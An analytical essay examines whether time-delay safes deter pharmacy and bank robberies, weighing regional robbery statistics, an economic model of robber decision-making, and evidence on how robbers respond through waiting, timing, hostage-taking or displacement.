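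The most recent Ontario figures come from Peel, the region just west of Toronto. Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025) reports that pharmacy robberies rose by 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, then fell by 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. Together, these changes put the 2024 figure about 90% below the 2022 peak but still about 70% above the 2020 level. The fall lasted at least two years, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

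Peel's police reported that 75% of attempted robberies in 2025, up to early November, were unsuccessful. This is some of the only evidence from pharmacies on interdiction. It suggests that many of the robbers who still came left with nothing, though the police gave neither the number of attempts nor the failure rate before the safes were introduced. If the earlier counts excluded failed attempts, some of the apparent deterrence may have been robbers who came and failed. Comparable Toronto counts for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

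The claim that every pharmacy uses the safes also needs qualifying, because it came from the pharmacies' own declarations. *Practice Insight*, a later article by the Ontario College of Pharmacists for its members, describes investigations that found pharmacies with no time-delay safe, narcotics on counters, safe doors left open and delays of less than five minutes. Some managers had signed false declarations. The College does not say how many pharmacies broke the rules. A robber at the entrance can't tell which pharmacies break the rules, so the signs may protect even one with an open safe, at least until robbers hear about it.

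### Alberta

Alberta required pharmacies to have time-delay safes from July 1, 2022, and robbers may have heard about them. Calgary had 89 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 58 in 2022 and three in 2023 by September 26, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023). Staff had left the safe open in all three of the 2023 robberies.

All three robbed pharmacies had open safes, but whether this shows that a closed safe gives almost perfect protection depends on how many Calgary pharmacies leave theirs open. If nearly all do during busy hours, three open safes out of three would be unsurprising, and the fall in robberies would owe more to the signs than to the locks. If few do, the pattern is striking even with only three cases. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia has warned its members that a safe left open all day gives no protection and may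 put other pharmacies at risk too.

Calgary's police had also set up an online chat group where pharmacies received descriptions of suspects and vehicles, and had encouraged better cameras. Many pharmacies had bought safes before they were required to. Global News described a Calgary robbery in which the criminals got away with little because the pharmacy, like most in the city, already had one. Early adoption may partly explain why robberies fell by a third in 2022, but it also makes July 2022 a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison.

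Alberta and Ontario are not wholly independent tests of time-delay safes, because regulators in both provinces cited British Columbia's success. Alberta's regulator wrote that robberies in British Columbia had fallen by 94%, but that figure is the reduced-model estimate for Vancouver alone.

In 2022, Calgary's robberies fell by 35% while Toronto's more than doubled. Toronto's fell the next year, around the time Ontario announced its own rule. A change in the national drug market would be unlikely to produce that sequence. The sequence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that each place acted at the height of a local surge, which would have faded anyway. A fair test would compare monthly counts across provinces with and without the rule, and control for arrests.

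### The American chains

American pharmacy chains adopted time-delay safes although no general law required them to, and most of the evidence about the safes comes from the companies. When British Columbia's regulator announced its programme, it cited one such claim, which CTV News reported as a 76% drop in robbery rates at Walgreens after the chain made similar changes in 2009.

CVS, another large chain, installed its first time-delay safes in Indianapolis in 2015, when the city had many pharmacy robberies. CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019) reported a 70% decline in robberies at its stores there. The company credits the safes "in combination with other measures" and does not separate their effects. By 2023, it had the safes in more than 9,000 stores and claimed a 50% decline in robberies across all locations with them, according to Newsday's *CVS installs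 time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores* (2023).

Neither CVS figure has a published comparison group. Indianapolis would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because CVS chose it when robberies were high. The smaller fall across the whole chain fits that explanation, but it also fits the safes having a larger effect where robbers are more active. Installation took about eight years, so CVS could have shown which explanation was right by publishing robbery counts for stores still waiting for their safes.

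Long Island had few pharmacy robberies left for the new safes to prevent. Nassau County, where some of the safes went, had recorded no pharmacy robberies for prescription drugs since at least the start of 2020.

### Is the wait worth it?

In Newsday, Robert McCrie, a professor of security management, says a safe can cost a pharmacy $1,000 or more, and that the cost made pharmacies slow to adopt them. Ontario allows no exemptions, according to *Time-Delayed Safes*, a Q&A from the province's pharmacy regulator, the Ontario College of Pharmacists. Even a pharmacy that stocks no narcotics must buy a safe, because it might stock them later. The Q&A adds that pharmacies can often add a timer to an existing safe for less, and that a robbery also costs money in sick leave, counselling and lost stock.

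Whether buying a safe makes sense depends heavily on how common robberies are. Newsday reported 647 armed robberies for controlled drugs at American pharmacies in 2018, and McCrie put the number of pharmacies at roughly 60,000, which works out to about one robbery a year for every 93 pharmacies. British Columbia had about 1,240 pharmacies, according to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC*, so its rate in 2015 before the rules was about one for every 21. A safe that works equally well in both places would prevent over four times as many robberies in British Columbia.

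The larger burden may be the time patients spend waiting. American pharmacies dispensed more than 41 million prescriptions for Adderall, a controlled stimulant, in 2021. If each prescription took an extra five minutes because a safe had to open, patients would wait a combined 390 years or so. If safes in every pharmacy also halved robberies from their 2018 level, in line with CVS's claim, they would prevent about 320 a year. That is more than a year of combined waiting for each robbery prevented, before counting any opioid prescriptions.

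That calculation overstates how long the safe makes patients wait, because it assumes that they would otherwise have had their medicine immediately. In the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Effectively Integrating a Time-Delayed Safe into Your Pharmacy’s Workflow*, two pharmacy managers describe how they avoid most of the delay. Staff enter the safe's code as soon as they start on a prescription, then type the prescription into the computer and check it while the timer runs. They fill several narcotic prescriptions each time the safe opens, and one pharmacy uses an audible timer so that nobody forgets to open it. At that pharmacy, the delay is shorter than the average time to fill a prescription.

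If only a tenth of the five minutes were extra, the total wait per robbery prevented would fall to about six weeks. But the regulator chose to feature these two managers, and neither gave measured waiting times. A pharmacy with a queue, or with only one pharmacist on duty, may not manage the delay as smoothly. The regulator tells patients that collecting a prescription may take a few extra minutes. In Alberta, some pharmacists initially resented the expense and the wait, but Peter Macek, a former president of the regulator's council, says they now treat it as normal.

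The delay may also put staff at risk. Jakleen Abdelmalak, a pharmacist in Mississauga, near Toronto, told insauga (*New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone*, 2024) that robbers arrive anxious and may suspect during the delay that someone has called the police. Robbers had hit her pharmacy twice in three days in April 2022, but not since. She considered the safes an effective deterrent overall, but knew of colleagues whom robbers had targeted despite them.

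Minutes of waiting are also hard to weigh against violence. In 2011, a man robbing a pharmacy in Medford, New York, for 10,000 hydrocodone pills shot and killed the pharmacist, his assistant and two customers. Such killings are rare, but preventing even one would justify a great deal of waiting. Most robberies do far less harm, and for those, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to the usual wait.

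Pharmacies might partly avoid choosing between quick service and security by using a dispenser that releases one patient's supply at once and keeps the rest behind the delay, much as some bank cash units give a teller a limited sum. Patients would hardly wait, but a robber could take that single supply just as quickly, and it is unclear how many robbers would still come for so little.

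## Why would a wait of a few minutes deter a robber?

A wait gives the police more time to arrive, and until the safe opens, a robber can take only what is outside it. A wait also weakens his threats, because even a frightened employee cannot open the safe sooner. Many robbers also want money or drugs urgently and may prefer a target where they can get them immediately. The evidence is best for the explanations based on police arrival and the smaller haul. The argument about threats is sound but largely untested, and urgency explains less than one might expect.

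### More time in which to be caught

Many robbers count on being quick. Morrison and O'Donnell, in *An Analysis of the Decision-Making Practices of Armed Robbers*, interviewed 88 men imprisoned for armed robberies committed in London in 1990. Two-thirds had thought arrest unlikely, because a robbery is over before the police can get there. They were largely right, since police arrived during only 2% of the city's armed robberies and attempts that year. Some said they had chosen the rush hour so that traffic would delay the police.

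A time-delay safe takes this advantage away from robbers. How much that matters depends on how quickly the risk of arrest builds up. The best data on this come from Italy, which had about as many bank robberies as the rest of Europe combined. *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2018) covers 4,969 Italian bank robberies from 2005 to 2007, leaving out the few that lasted more than half an hour. Branch managers had reported how long each robbery took, how much the robbers got and whether the police arrested anyone. The average robbery lasted 4.27 minutes and brought in about €16,000, and 6.6% led to an arrest.

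Mastrobuoni and Rivers model a robber who is deciding when to leave. Each extra minute brings him more money but also gives the police another minute to arrive. He chooses the time t that makes this as large as possible:

[1 − F(t)] × E[y] × t − F(t) × D

Here F(t) is the probability that the police catch the robber before minute t. E[y] is the haul he expects per minute, counting only his own share if he has accomplices. D is what Mastrobuoni and Rivers call the disutility of prison, the amount in euros that he would pay to avoid his sentence once caught. The first part is what he keeps if he gets away, weighted by the chance of that happening, and the second is D, weighted by his chance of being caught.

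The best moment to leave, t*, satisfies this condition, which is the paper's own equation rearranged:

E[y] = λ(t*) × (E[y] × t* + D)

The new symbol, λ(t*), is the arrest hazard at that moment, meaning the chance that a robber who has not yet been caught will be caught in the next minute. The left side is what he would take by staying another minute. The right side is the hazard multiplied by what he stands to lose, which is the money he has already collected plus the cost of prison. He leaves when the left side no longer exceeds the right.

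A robber gains nothing while he waits for a safe to open. He should therefore leave at once, unless he expects the safe to hold enough to make up for the whole wait.

The condition also gives a rough idea of how long a wait would deter a robber. If he leaves when one more minute would have brought him €2,000, he is treating a minute of risk as equivalent to losing about €2,000. The average Italian robber's share was €8,732, or roughly €2,000 a minute. At that rate, a five-minute wait is equivalent to losing about €10,000, more than his usual share of an entire robbery, and a 15-minute wait is equivalent to losing more than €30,000.

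This estimate assumes that he could have kept collecting money at the same rate. Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that hauls rose roughly in proportion to time, and they think tellers rarely ran out of cash. But they were comparing different robberies, and robbers who found more money may have stayed longer to collect it. If a robber left because little was still within easy reach, another minute would have brought him less than €2,000, and avoiding the risk of staying was also worth less than that to him.

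#### How fast does the risk grow?

Of the 4,969 robberies, 20 (0.4%) led to an arrest in the first minute. Of the 4,677 that lasted longer than a minute, 71 (1.5%) led to an arrest in the second minute. The average across all the robberies was also about 1.5% a minute.

These figures overstate the danger of staying, because 41% of the arrests came after the robbers had left the bank but are counted in the minute they left. According to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, staying longer seems to have had almost no effect on the chance of a later arrest, so only arrests during the robbery should count as a risk of waiting. If these made up 59% of the total in every minute, the hazard was about 0.2% in the first minute and 0.9% in the second, and averaged 0.9% overall.

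The estimated hazard for any single minute is also unreliable. *Optimizing Behavior During Bank Robberies* (Mastrobuoni, 2009), an earlier version of the study, notes that managers tended to round the length of longer robberies to 10, 15 or 20 minutes.

Suppose a robber waits for a safe to open and collects nothing in the meantime. The table shows his chance of arrest during the wait under three assumptions.

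| Length of wait | Constant hazard of 0.9% a minute | Constant hazard of 1.5% a minute | Police expected at minute eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 9% | 14% | 83% |
| 15 minutes | 13% | 20% | 100% |

For the last column, an employee sets off a silent alarm as the countdown starts, and the police are equally likely to arrive at any time between five and 11 minutes later.

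If each minute of waiting carries about the same risk of arrest, then even at the lower rate, a 15-minute wait adds a 13% chance of arrest to a crime that normally carries a 6.6% chance. A robber who expects a large haul might still accept that risk.

If the police are on their way, a robber runs no risk of arrest in the first five minutes but will probably be caught if he stays for the next five. The delay therefore has to last until the police arrive, or nearly that long. A robber who waited five minutes and took two more to empty the safe would have a two in three chance of escaping.

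The risk of arrest per minute in the Italian robberies looks closer to constant. Counting all arrests, it was about 1.7% over the first five minutes and 1.1% after that, with no sign of a sudden rise around minute eight. Perhaps nobody had managed to call the police in many of these robberies, and the robbers who stayed longest may have been the ones with good reason to think nobody had.

British Columbia's five-minute minimum delay for pharmacy safes is longer than the average Italian bank robbery. Only 12% of the robberies that Mastrobuoni and Rivers studied lasted more than five minutes. A robber who waited out even the minimum delay would stay longer than most of those robbers did, though he may still have time to get away before the police arrive.

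#### Does the risk keep robbers away?

A simpler comparison shows little difference in arrest rates between shorter and longer robberies. Mastrobuoni reported that, among robberies of up to nine minutes, 6.28% of those lasting three minutes or less led to an arrest, compared with 6.43% of the longer ones. The longer robberies took about two and a half minutes more on average, which at 0.9% a minute should have added about two percentage points. Skill may explain why the increase was smaller, as robbers in the longer raids more often worked in teams and carried guns, and better-organised robbers could stay longer with less risk. But an extra minute may also have raised the risk of arrest by less than the model implies.

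The model's estimate of how much robbers dread prison should be treated with similar caution. Its median value for D is about €285,000, and the average sentence for convicted bank robbers in Piedmont, the region around Turin, was 3.5 years. Mastrobuoni and Rivers inferred D from how soon robbers left, rather than by asking them what they would pay to stay out of prison, and assumed that robbers judged the hazard accurately. In this model, a robber who always leaves after three minutes out of habit is indistinguishable from one who has carefully weighed his sentence.

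The study also measures how long robbers stay inside, which is a separate question from whether they go in at all. On its estimates, the risk of prison outweighed the expected haul by an average of €12,782 per robber. Mastrobuoni and Rivers suggest that robbers must get something else from the crime, such as a rush from the violence. Or perhaps robbers underestimate their chances of arrest. Either way, they went ahead with a crime that was already a bad bet, and a somewhat worse bet might not have deterred them. The Italian data are therefore better evidence that a robber would leave before the safe opened than that he would never have come.

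### Less to take at once

A robber who does not intend to wait for the safe to open can take only what is in the till. Knowing how little the till holds could deter him even if he gave no thought to the police.

Morrison and O'Donnell asked their London robbers for the smallest sum that would have made the robbery worth doing. 22% said less than £500, 19% said £500 to £1,000, 28% said £1,000 to £5,000, and the remaining third said at least £5,000. Every man who named a minimum had expected to get at least that much. Among those who got less than they expected, two out of three said they would not have committed the robbery if they had known how little they would get.

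Keeping less than £500 within reach would probably have put off fewer of these men than the nearly four-fifths their answers suggest. They were describing robberies they had already chosen, often of banks or security vans, and a man who wants £5,000 from a bank might accept £300 from a corner shop on another day. They were also speaking from prison, about three years later. Morrison and O'Donnell stressed that some robbers would settle for very little, and doubted that businesses could cut the cash on their counters much further.

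Robbers do seem to learn what to expect. The London men's expectations broadly matched police records for the kinds of business they robbed. So if time-delay safes reduce the usual haul from betting shops or pharmacies, robbers will probably find out eventually, whether or not they read the signs. Some deterrence would then come late, as Clarke and McGrath suspected it had in Victoria.

Security devices also appear to work mainly by reducing what robbers get. In the Italian data, robbers took about 4% less per minute for each additional device at a branch, and Mastrobuoni and Rivers concluded that devices did more to reduce hauls than to increase arrests. They counted time-delay devices but did not report a separate result for them. Part of the pattern may also reflect which robbers chose which banks.

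Mastrobuoni and Rivers classed time-delay devices, along with alarms and banknote tracing, as invisible to robbers, so the devices in these banks probably deterred few robbers.

Betting shops must keep some cash at the counter, but a pharmacy can keep nearly all its opioids in the safe between prescriptions, so a robber who wants oxycodone and won't wait may leave with none. This difference might help explain why robberies appear to have fallen more at Vancouver's pharmacies than at Victoria's betting shops, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

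### An employee who cannot comply

A robber's threat works only if the victim believes that he will be hurt if he refuses and safe if he obeys. If he expects to die either way, he might as well fight. *Creating the Illusion of Impending Death* (Wright and Decker, 1997), based on interviews with 86 active armed robbers in St. Louis, Missouri, gives a typical opening: "This is a robbery, don't make it a murder!" Wright and Decker point out that this line reassures the victim as well as frightening him.

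An employee can't open a time-delay safe immediately, however much a robber frightens him. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up the power to concede, as long as their opponents know they have done so. An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so trying to frighten it into retreating is pointless.

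The same reasoning applies to a shop. A robber has a reason to come if he expects that threatening the clerk will get him the money. If the clerk cannot open the safe, threatening or hurting him will not get it open any sooner, so a robber who knows this in advance has less reason to come.

The delay deters robbers only if nobody on the premises can override it. If a manager has a code that opens the safe immediately, a robber can again gain by making threats. Such a safe could even be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because a robber who suspects that a code exists has a reason to keep hurting people until somebody gives it to him. The Northampton gang beat the cashier for hours because they knew he had a combination that worked. A telephone override has the same flaw if the person at the other end will release the safe to save an employee's life. Staff also defeat the delay when they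 leave the safe open, as some did in Calgary's pharmacies.

The robber must also know about the delay and believe it is real. Robbers are used to victims who hold things back, and some of those Wright and Decker interviewed routinely accused victims of lying about having handed over everything, to see whether they would produce more. Such a robber may think that a clerk who truthfully says the safe won't open is lying too. Most of the robbers said they responded to refusal with violence, usually short of killing, although a few said they would rather give up and leave. At Great Barrington, the gang's leader believed the cashier only after trying the vault himself.

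Warning signs and locks with a countdown display are useful partly because they let a robber check the delay without taking the employee's word for it. Using the same safe in every shop may also help a chain, because a robber who has met the delay at one branch will know to expect it at the next.

A time-delay safe only partly fits Schelling's argument, however, because the employee can still comply after a wait. A robber who is prepared to stay can force him to enter the code and then stand over him until the door opens. The robber can't shorten the delay with threats, but it deters him only if he also dislikes the wait, which increases his risk of arrest.

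Businesses usually tell their staff to hand over money without arguing, because resistance gets people hurt. Morrison and O'Donnell worried that this advice had persuaded some hesitant men that robbery was low-risk. A time-delay safe solves this problem for employers, because a clerk can follow the advice and enter the code as soon as he is told to, and the robber still has to wait.

Nobody seems to have tested the argument on its own. A fair test would compare shops with the same amount of cash and the same signs, where staff could override the delay in only some of the shops. Few employers would agree to that.

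### A robber who needs the money now

The same St. Louis interviews are the best evidence on why robbers are in a hurry. *Robbers on Robbery* (Wright and Decker, 2002) found that the most common motive was a pressing need for cash. Of the 59 robbers who said what they did with the money, 40 spent most of it on things like drugs, drink and gambling. Many went from one financial crisis to the next. They preferred robbery to other crimes because it usually produced cash rather than goods they would have to sell.

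Ordinary impatience is far too weak to explain why a robber would give up a large haul to avoid a 15-minute wait. A robber who wants money tonight can still have it tonight if the safe takes 15 minutes to open. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite their own earlier estimate that Italian offenders valued something a year away at 74% of its value today, which makes them very impatient. Even at that rate, a 15-minute delay would take only about nine cents off the value of €10,000. People may be far more impatient over minutes than over years, though, especially if they are in withdrawal from a drug.

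Need could even make a robber more willing to wait. The St. Louis robbers tended to feel pressure to act quickly, but they also tended to see no realistic alternative to robbery. A robber who sees no alternative may wait longer at a safe than the Italian model predicts, because he will still need money if he leaves with nothing.

Urgency probably matters more when the robber has other targets. If two shops are equally close and only one has a time-delay safe, a robber who needs money quickly has a reason to choose the other, which would only displace the robbery. Wright and Decker similarly thought that physical security in general did little to reduce the number of people who want to rob.

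Only 12% of Wright and Decker's robbers, about 10 people, usually robbed businesses. Most robbed individuals in the street, often drug dealers and others who were unlikely to go to the police. The few who preferred businesses said they could count on finding a reasonable amount of cash there. This somewhat supports the idea that cash limits deter robbers, but it is little evidence of how a commercial robber would react to a delay.

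### Do robbers think ahead enough to be deterred?

Most of these explanations assume that a robber considers the delay before he acts, but many robbers seem to think little beforehand. Morrison and O'Donnell summarise several studies of this. Feeney interviewed 113 robbers in California, just over half of whom had used guns. Most said they had done no planning, only one in 20 had planned in any detail, and more than 60% had not thought about being caught. Kapardis interviewed 100 armed robbers in Melbourne and found that they had carried out almost two-thirds of their robberies within 24 hours of having the idea, and just under half within six hours. Almost half had been drinking beforehand.

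Other studies describe more careful offenders. Harding and Blake found that robbers in Western Australia who used guns did some planning and were likely to have looked into a target's security beforehand. According to CREST's *Criminal Decision-Making*, a review from a British security-threat research centre, the share of offenders who planned ranged from 14% to 87% across 15 studies of various crimes. The range is wide partly because the studies defined planning differently, from watching a place for a few moments to preparing for months. The review also found that offenders generally plan more for complicated crimes and well-protected targets, and a bank or pharmacy should usually be better protected than a passer-by.

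A robber who doesn't plan may still behave as if he had thought about the risk. Morrison and O'Donnell compare him to a smoker, who doesn't decide whether to smoke each time he lights a cigarette. Experienced robbers may have decided long ago to go in, take what is on the counter and leave. More than two-thirds of the bank robbers sentenced in Turin had earlier convictions for similar crimes, and many of the rest were sentenced for several robberies at once. Such men could leave after three minutes out of habit, without weighing the risk. That habit would protect the safe's contents as well as a deliberate decision would, but it would not keep the robber from coming.

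A robber who is drunk or in a hurry may not notice the sign on the door, so the delay is less likely to deter him, but he will still find the safe shut. Businesses that face many such robbers can therefore be more confident that a time-delay safe will reduce their losses than that it will reduce the number of robberies.

Signs can still influence some robbers who plan little. What a man sees from the pavement may matter more to him if he decided to rob a shop two hours ago than if he has spent weeks studying one target. Wright and Decker took some of the St. Louis robbers back to the sites of recent robberies and asked why they had chosen those places. The robbers had generally looked for one or two features, above all good hiding places and escape routes, and had nearly ignored the rest. In choosing victims, they mainly wanted someone with plenty of cash. Such people are likely to ignore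 a long notice listing cameras, alarms and procedures. A short one saying that staff cannot reach the money or drugs is more likely to work, because robbers already consider what they can get.

It may also be better to stress the small haul than the risk of arrest. According to CREST's *Criminal Decision Making*, offenders who have avoided being caught tend to play down the immediate risks of later crimes. Nearly half of Morrison and O'Donnell's robbers claimed at least five other armed robberies for which they had not been convicted, so a warning about the police would have contradicted their own experience.

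CREST also reports that offenders judge risk partly from the experiences of acquaintances and former accomplices. People who never read a sign could therefore still hear about a safe that would not open.

For other robbers, the sign's effect may depend on where it is posted. One man in St. Louis told Wright and Decker that he and his partners pulled down their ski masks just before they walked through the door, and that from then on they were committed. He would have had to see the sign from the street, because at the counter it would have been too late to deter him.

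## What do robbers do when the safe will not open at once?

Most robbers seem to leave, often with whatever they can reach outside the safe, but at least one organised crew waited for up to an hour. Others avoid the wait by coming when the safe is already open, or by robbing someone else, which is called displacement. Nobody seems to have counted how often each response happens, and the evidence for several is only a handful of cases. There is more research on displacement and violence, but most of it concerns guards and bulletproof screens.

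### Leaving with nothing, or with what is outside the safe

In the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *An effective deterrent* (2022), Edmonton detective David Green says that robbers who encounter a time-delay safe mostly give up and leave. He gives no figures, and he was defending a rule that police had recommended. Police in Peel later reported that three-quarters of attempted pharmacy robberies failed, which fits his account. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says only that slowing a robbery down will sometimes make the robber abandon it.

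Other robbers look for something else to take. In Rochester, Minnesota, two men, one with a knife, forced their way into a phone shop at closing time and took the manager to the safe. He told them it had a 10-minute wait. According to the criminal complaint, as KROC-AM News reported it, they began rummaging through a box of returned phones, and the manager locked himself in the safe room while they were distracted. Another employee suffered a deep cut to the leg in the struggle that followed. A regional manager who was watching through the shop's cameras had called the police, who arrested both men in the shopping centre's car park.

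Bankers tell similar stories about cash. In *Time Delay Locks* (Hurst, 2001), an online discussion among American bankers, one wrote that a man had robbed a branch with a delay lock but no warning sign, and left with much less than he could have taken. Another bank kept its large notes behind a time lock and its small ones in an ordinary day vault, so that a robber could take a bundle of singles and fives, think he had done well, and perhaps leave sooner. These anecdotes come from people who liked the locks, and a bank that had a bad experience may have been less willing to describe it.

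### Waiting for the safe to open

In 2019, a crew robbed at least 15 phone shops in north Texas and southern California. They came in disguise, held staff and customers at gunpoint and made an employee open the safe. The Dallas Observer reports that they stayed from a few minutes to an hour, depending on how long the safe took to open. While they waited, they kept everyone tied up with zip ties or phone chargers and stayed on the phone with a lookout outside. The U.S. Department of Justice said they stole more than $600,000 worth of phones, tablets and watches.

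That is about $40,000 a shop, or $8,000 to $20,000 each for a crew of two to five, before allowing for the lower price that stolen goods may sell for. A robber who faced the same risk and feared prison as much as the average Italian bank robber would have treated a 15-minute wait as a loss of more than €30,000. The crew presumably thought their risk was lower, since their captives could not call the police and the lookout could warn them if a patrol car came.

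Their precautions may also have helped to convict them. Investigators used location data to identify phones that had been near the robberies, and found that two suspects had been on a call to each other throughout one robbery. A court sentenced the leader to 45 years in prison. For a crew like this, a long wait may raise the chance of a later arrest more than the chance of an arrest at the scene.

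It is unclear how many robbers would wait like this. Few of the Italian bank robberies of 2005–07 lasted more than five minutes. In later figures from BlogSicilia, 76% of robberies took ten minutes or less, which suggests about a quarter took longer. Robberies would get longer if more robbers waited for safes, but they could also get longer for other reasons.

### Arriving when the safe is open

A robber who knows when the safe will open doesn't have to wait inside the shop. Dunckel warned that a badly placed or carelessly used delay lock can increase the danger. If the safe is in public view, a robber can see an employee dial the combination and come back 15 minutes later to open the safe. He then knows how long the delay lasts and can time his next visit to arrive as it ends.

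The safe is also vulnerable during its opening window. If the employee who started the timer is serving a customer during those two or three minutes, anyone who can reach the safe can make the final turn of the dial, without a weapon or the combination. Besides a second safe, Dunckel recommended putting the delayed one out of sight and stopping staff from hinting at how long the delay lasts.

This advice partly conflicts with the case for publicity. A sign has to warn robbers of the delay, but it can leave out the length. A countdown display lets a clerk prove that he can't open the safe, but also shows anyone watching when it will open. Ontario's pharmacies set their safes to varying delays, according to insauga, so a robber who has timed one can't assume that the next has the same delay. None of this helps if staff leave the safe open, which Green told the Alberta College of Pharmacy he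 had seen at a number of pharmacies.

Robbers can also time a raid around a cash delivery. Bankers' Hotline's *Predictable Time?* (1995) describes three armed men who burst into an American bank half an hour after a cash delivery from the Federal Reserve. They pushed nine employees and twelve customers into the vault, took everything they could find and left within seven minutes. The newsletter advised banks to vary their delivery times.

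Robbers in Italy also took more money outside business hours. They took about €21,000 in the average bank robbery in 2009, according to Blitz Quotidiano, but €41,000 before opening and €68,000 after closing to the public. Staff may have more cash out of the safe at those times, though the robbers who chose those times may also have been more skilled.

In January 2026, three people travelled from New York to a pharmacy near Philadelphia and attacked a driver who was unloading weight-loss drugs. CBS News reports that callers had asked the pharmacy about its delivery schedule in the days before. Police recovered the drugs and arrested all three within minutes. A safe inside the pharmacy could not have protected boxes that were still being unloaded, but there is no evidence that the robbers chose the delivery because of a safe.

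### Taking hostages to gain time

Some gangs avoid waiting at the bank by holding an employee's family elsewhere and sending the employee to fetch the money. Police and journalists in Britain and Ireland call this a tiger kidnapping, because the gang stalks its victim first. The gangs at Great Barrington and Northampton did something similar in the 1870s, but they went to the vault themselves.

A gang that holds hostages can wait for hours. *Robbery and abduction at Irishtown, Dublin on the 4/1/10* (Garda Síochána, 2010), published by the Irish police, describes armed men entering a house at about 6.30 a.m. and seizing a security company employee, his mother and his niece. The employee collected cash from a delivery van at a Dublin bank at around 11.30. A 15-minute delay would hardly trouble a gang that had planned for a five-hour wait. A time lock might force the gang to hold the family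 until the bank opened, but it would not stop the employee from taking the money out afterwards.

Employees under this kind of pressure may also override a delay if they can. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* reported in 2004 that gangs in Northern Ireland were forcing staff to bypass security mechanisms while their families were held hostage. That year, thieves used a kidnapping to take £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, according to The Independent. In 2009, a Bank of Ireland employee filled four laundry bags with €7 million and drove away while his partner and two others were held hostage. Nobody appears to have challenged him, and the bank had not followed the procedures agreed after earlier kidnappings.

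#### Did time locks increase these kidnappings?

Nobody seems to have shown that time locks led robbers to kidnap people. Lally, in *Staff with access to cash can improve their security*, gives the best-known account of how better security may have led to kidnapping in Ireland. Banks made their branches harder to rob, partly by fitting door buzzers, so gangs turned to cash vans. In 2005, a large police operation almost stopped the van robberies, and gangs began taking families hostage. This is a plausible case of displacement, but it comes from a journalist and does not mention time locks. Paramilitaries in Northern Ireland had already developed the method for their own reasons.

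Time locks were more clearly a response, at least in part, to the kidnappings, as they were in the 1870s. The Irish Times reports about 20 similar raids in the five years after a gang took €3 million from a security company employee, after which companies installed more time locks. They also agreed not to hand over a ransom until the police knew about the kidnapping and had time to react.

It would be hard to test whether the locks caused more kidnappings. According to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, tiger kidnapping is a label for several offences and has no legal definition of its own, so it is difficult to count cases consistently, let alone compare banks with and without time locks.

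The closest thing to a test is Grandjean's (1990) *Bank Robberies and Physical Security in Switzerland*, which looked at 93 bank robberies by groups, some of which had taken hostages outside the bank beforehand so that they could get in when it was closed. Only 13 of the robberies were at banks with both screened tellers and protected staff entrances, but five of those 13 involved hostages, compared with four of the 80 at other banks.

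Grandjean concluded that there was little evidence that protection had led to hostage-taking, because the numbers for fully protected banks and other banks were nearly equal. But that comparison depends on how many banks had full protection, which he doesn't report. If fewer than about 56% of Swiss banks did, fully protected banks were more likely than others to suffer a robbery of this kind. Even so, protection may not have caused any extra kidnappings. It may have stopped ordinary robberies, so that kidnappings made up a larger share of those that remained.

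### Robbing somewhere else

The last response is to choose another target. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, crime can be displaced to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. Robbers change the time when they wait for a delivery and the method when they kidnap a cashier's family.

A thief can also avoid the staff by coming at night. In summer 2026, burglars targeted eight New York pharmacies between 4 and 5 a.m. and failed to get into three, according to *$50K worth of meds stolen in serial pharmacy burglaries* (Kriegstein, 2026). Police put the stolen medicine at around $50,000, although the individual hauls in the article add up to more than $67,000. One haul included cash from a safe. A time delay matters little in such a burglary, because nobody is there to enter the code and the safe has to withstand force. There is no evidence that safes drove these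 burglars to work at night.

The evidence on whether robbers change targets is mixed. Clarke and McGrath report a small rise in subway robberies after New York's buses stopped carrying change. They also cite three Australian interview studies in which robbers said they would turn to other premises if a target became harder to rob. But robbers who say this in an interview may not be able to find another target that pays as well.

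#### Australian banks

*Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies* (Clarke, Field and McGrath, 1991) looked for this kind of displacement in Victoria. Australian banks had introduced cameras, guards, dye bombs and time-delay locks, and were installing bulletproof or pop-up screens. Robberies with firearms fell sharply in 1988, at banks and everywhere else.

| Target in Victoria | 1987 | 1988 | Change |
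|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 110 | 46 | −58% |
| Building societies, betting shops and payrolls | 55 | 40 | −27% |
| Service stations, pharmacies and motels | 120 | 82 | −32% |
| Convenience stores and other shops | 152 | 94 | −38% |
| Homes, streets and other targets | 76 | 60 | −21% |

Clarke and colleagues then used regression models to allow for the season and the long-term rise in robbery. They found no displacement to banks in other states and only a "hint" of displacement to service stations, pharmacies and motels.

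However, Clarke and colleagues doubted that security had caused the fall in bank robberies. The fall was too sudden to result from measures that banks had been introducing gradually, unless the number of screens had reached some critical point. Police had recently arrested several prolific robbers, including one charged with 18 bank robberies, and had cracked down on known robbers after the murder of two officers in 1988. Imprisoned robbers cannot switch to service stations, so if arrests caused much of the fall, the study provides little evidence of what robbers do when a bank becomes harder to rob.

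#### Swiss and Italian banks

Grandjean's Swiss study found that robberies shifted from banks with full bulletproof screens to banks without them. It compared 152 banks that were robbed between 1979 and 1985 with 152 that were not. Tellers sat behind a full bulletproof screen at 34% of the robbed banks and 65% of the others. In 1979, almost half the banks had no such screens, and these banks had 58% of the robberies. By 1985, only a quarter had none, but they still had 39% of the robberies. An unscreened bank was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be robbed as a screened one in 1979, and about 1.9 times as likely in 1985.

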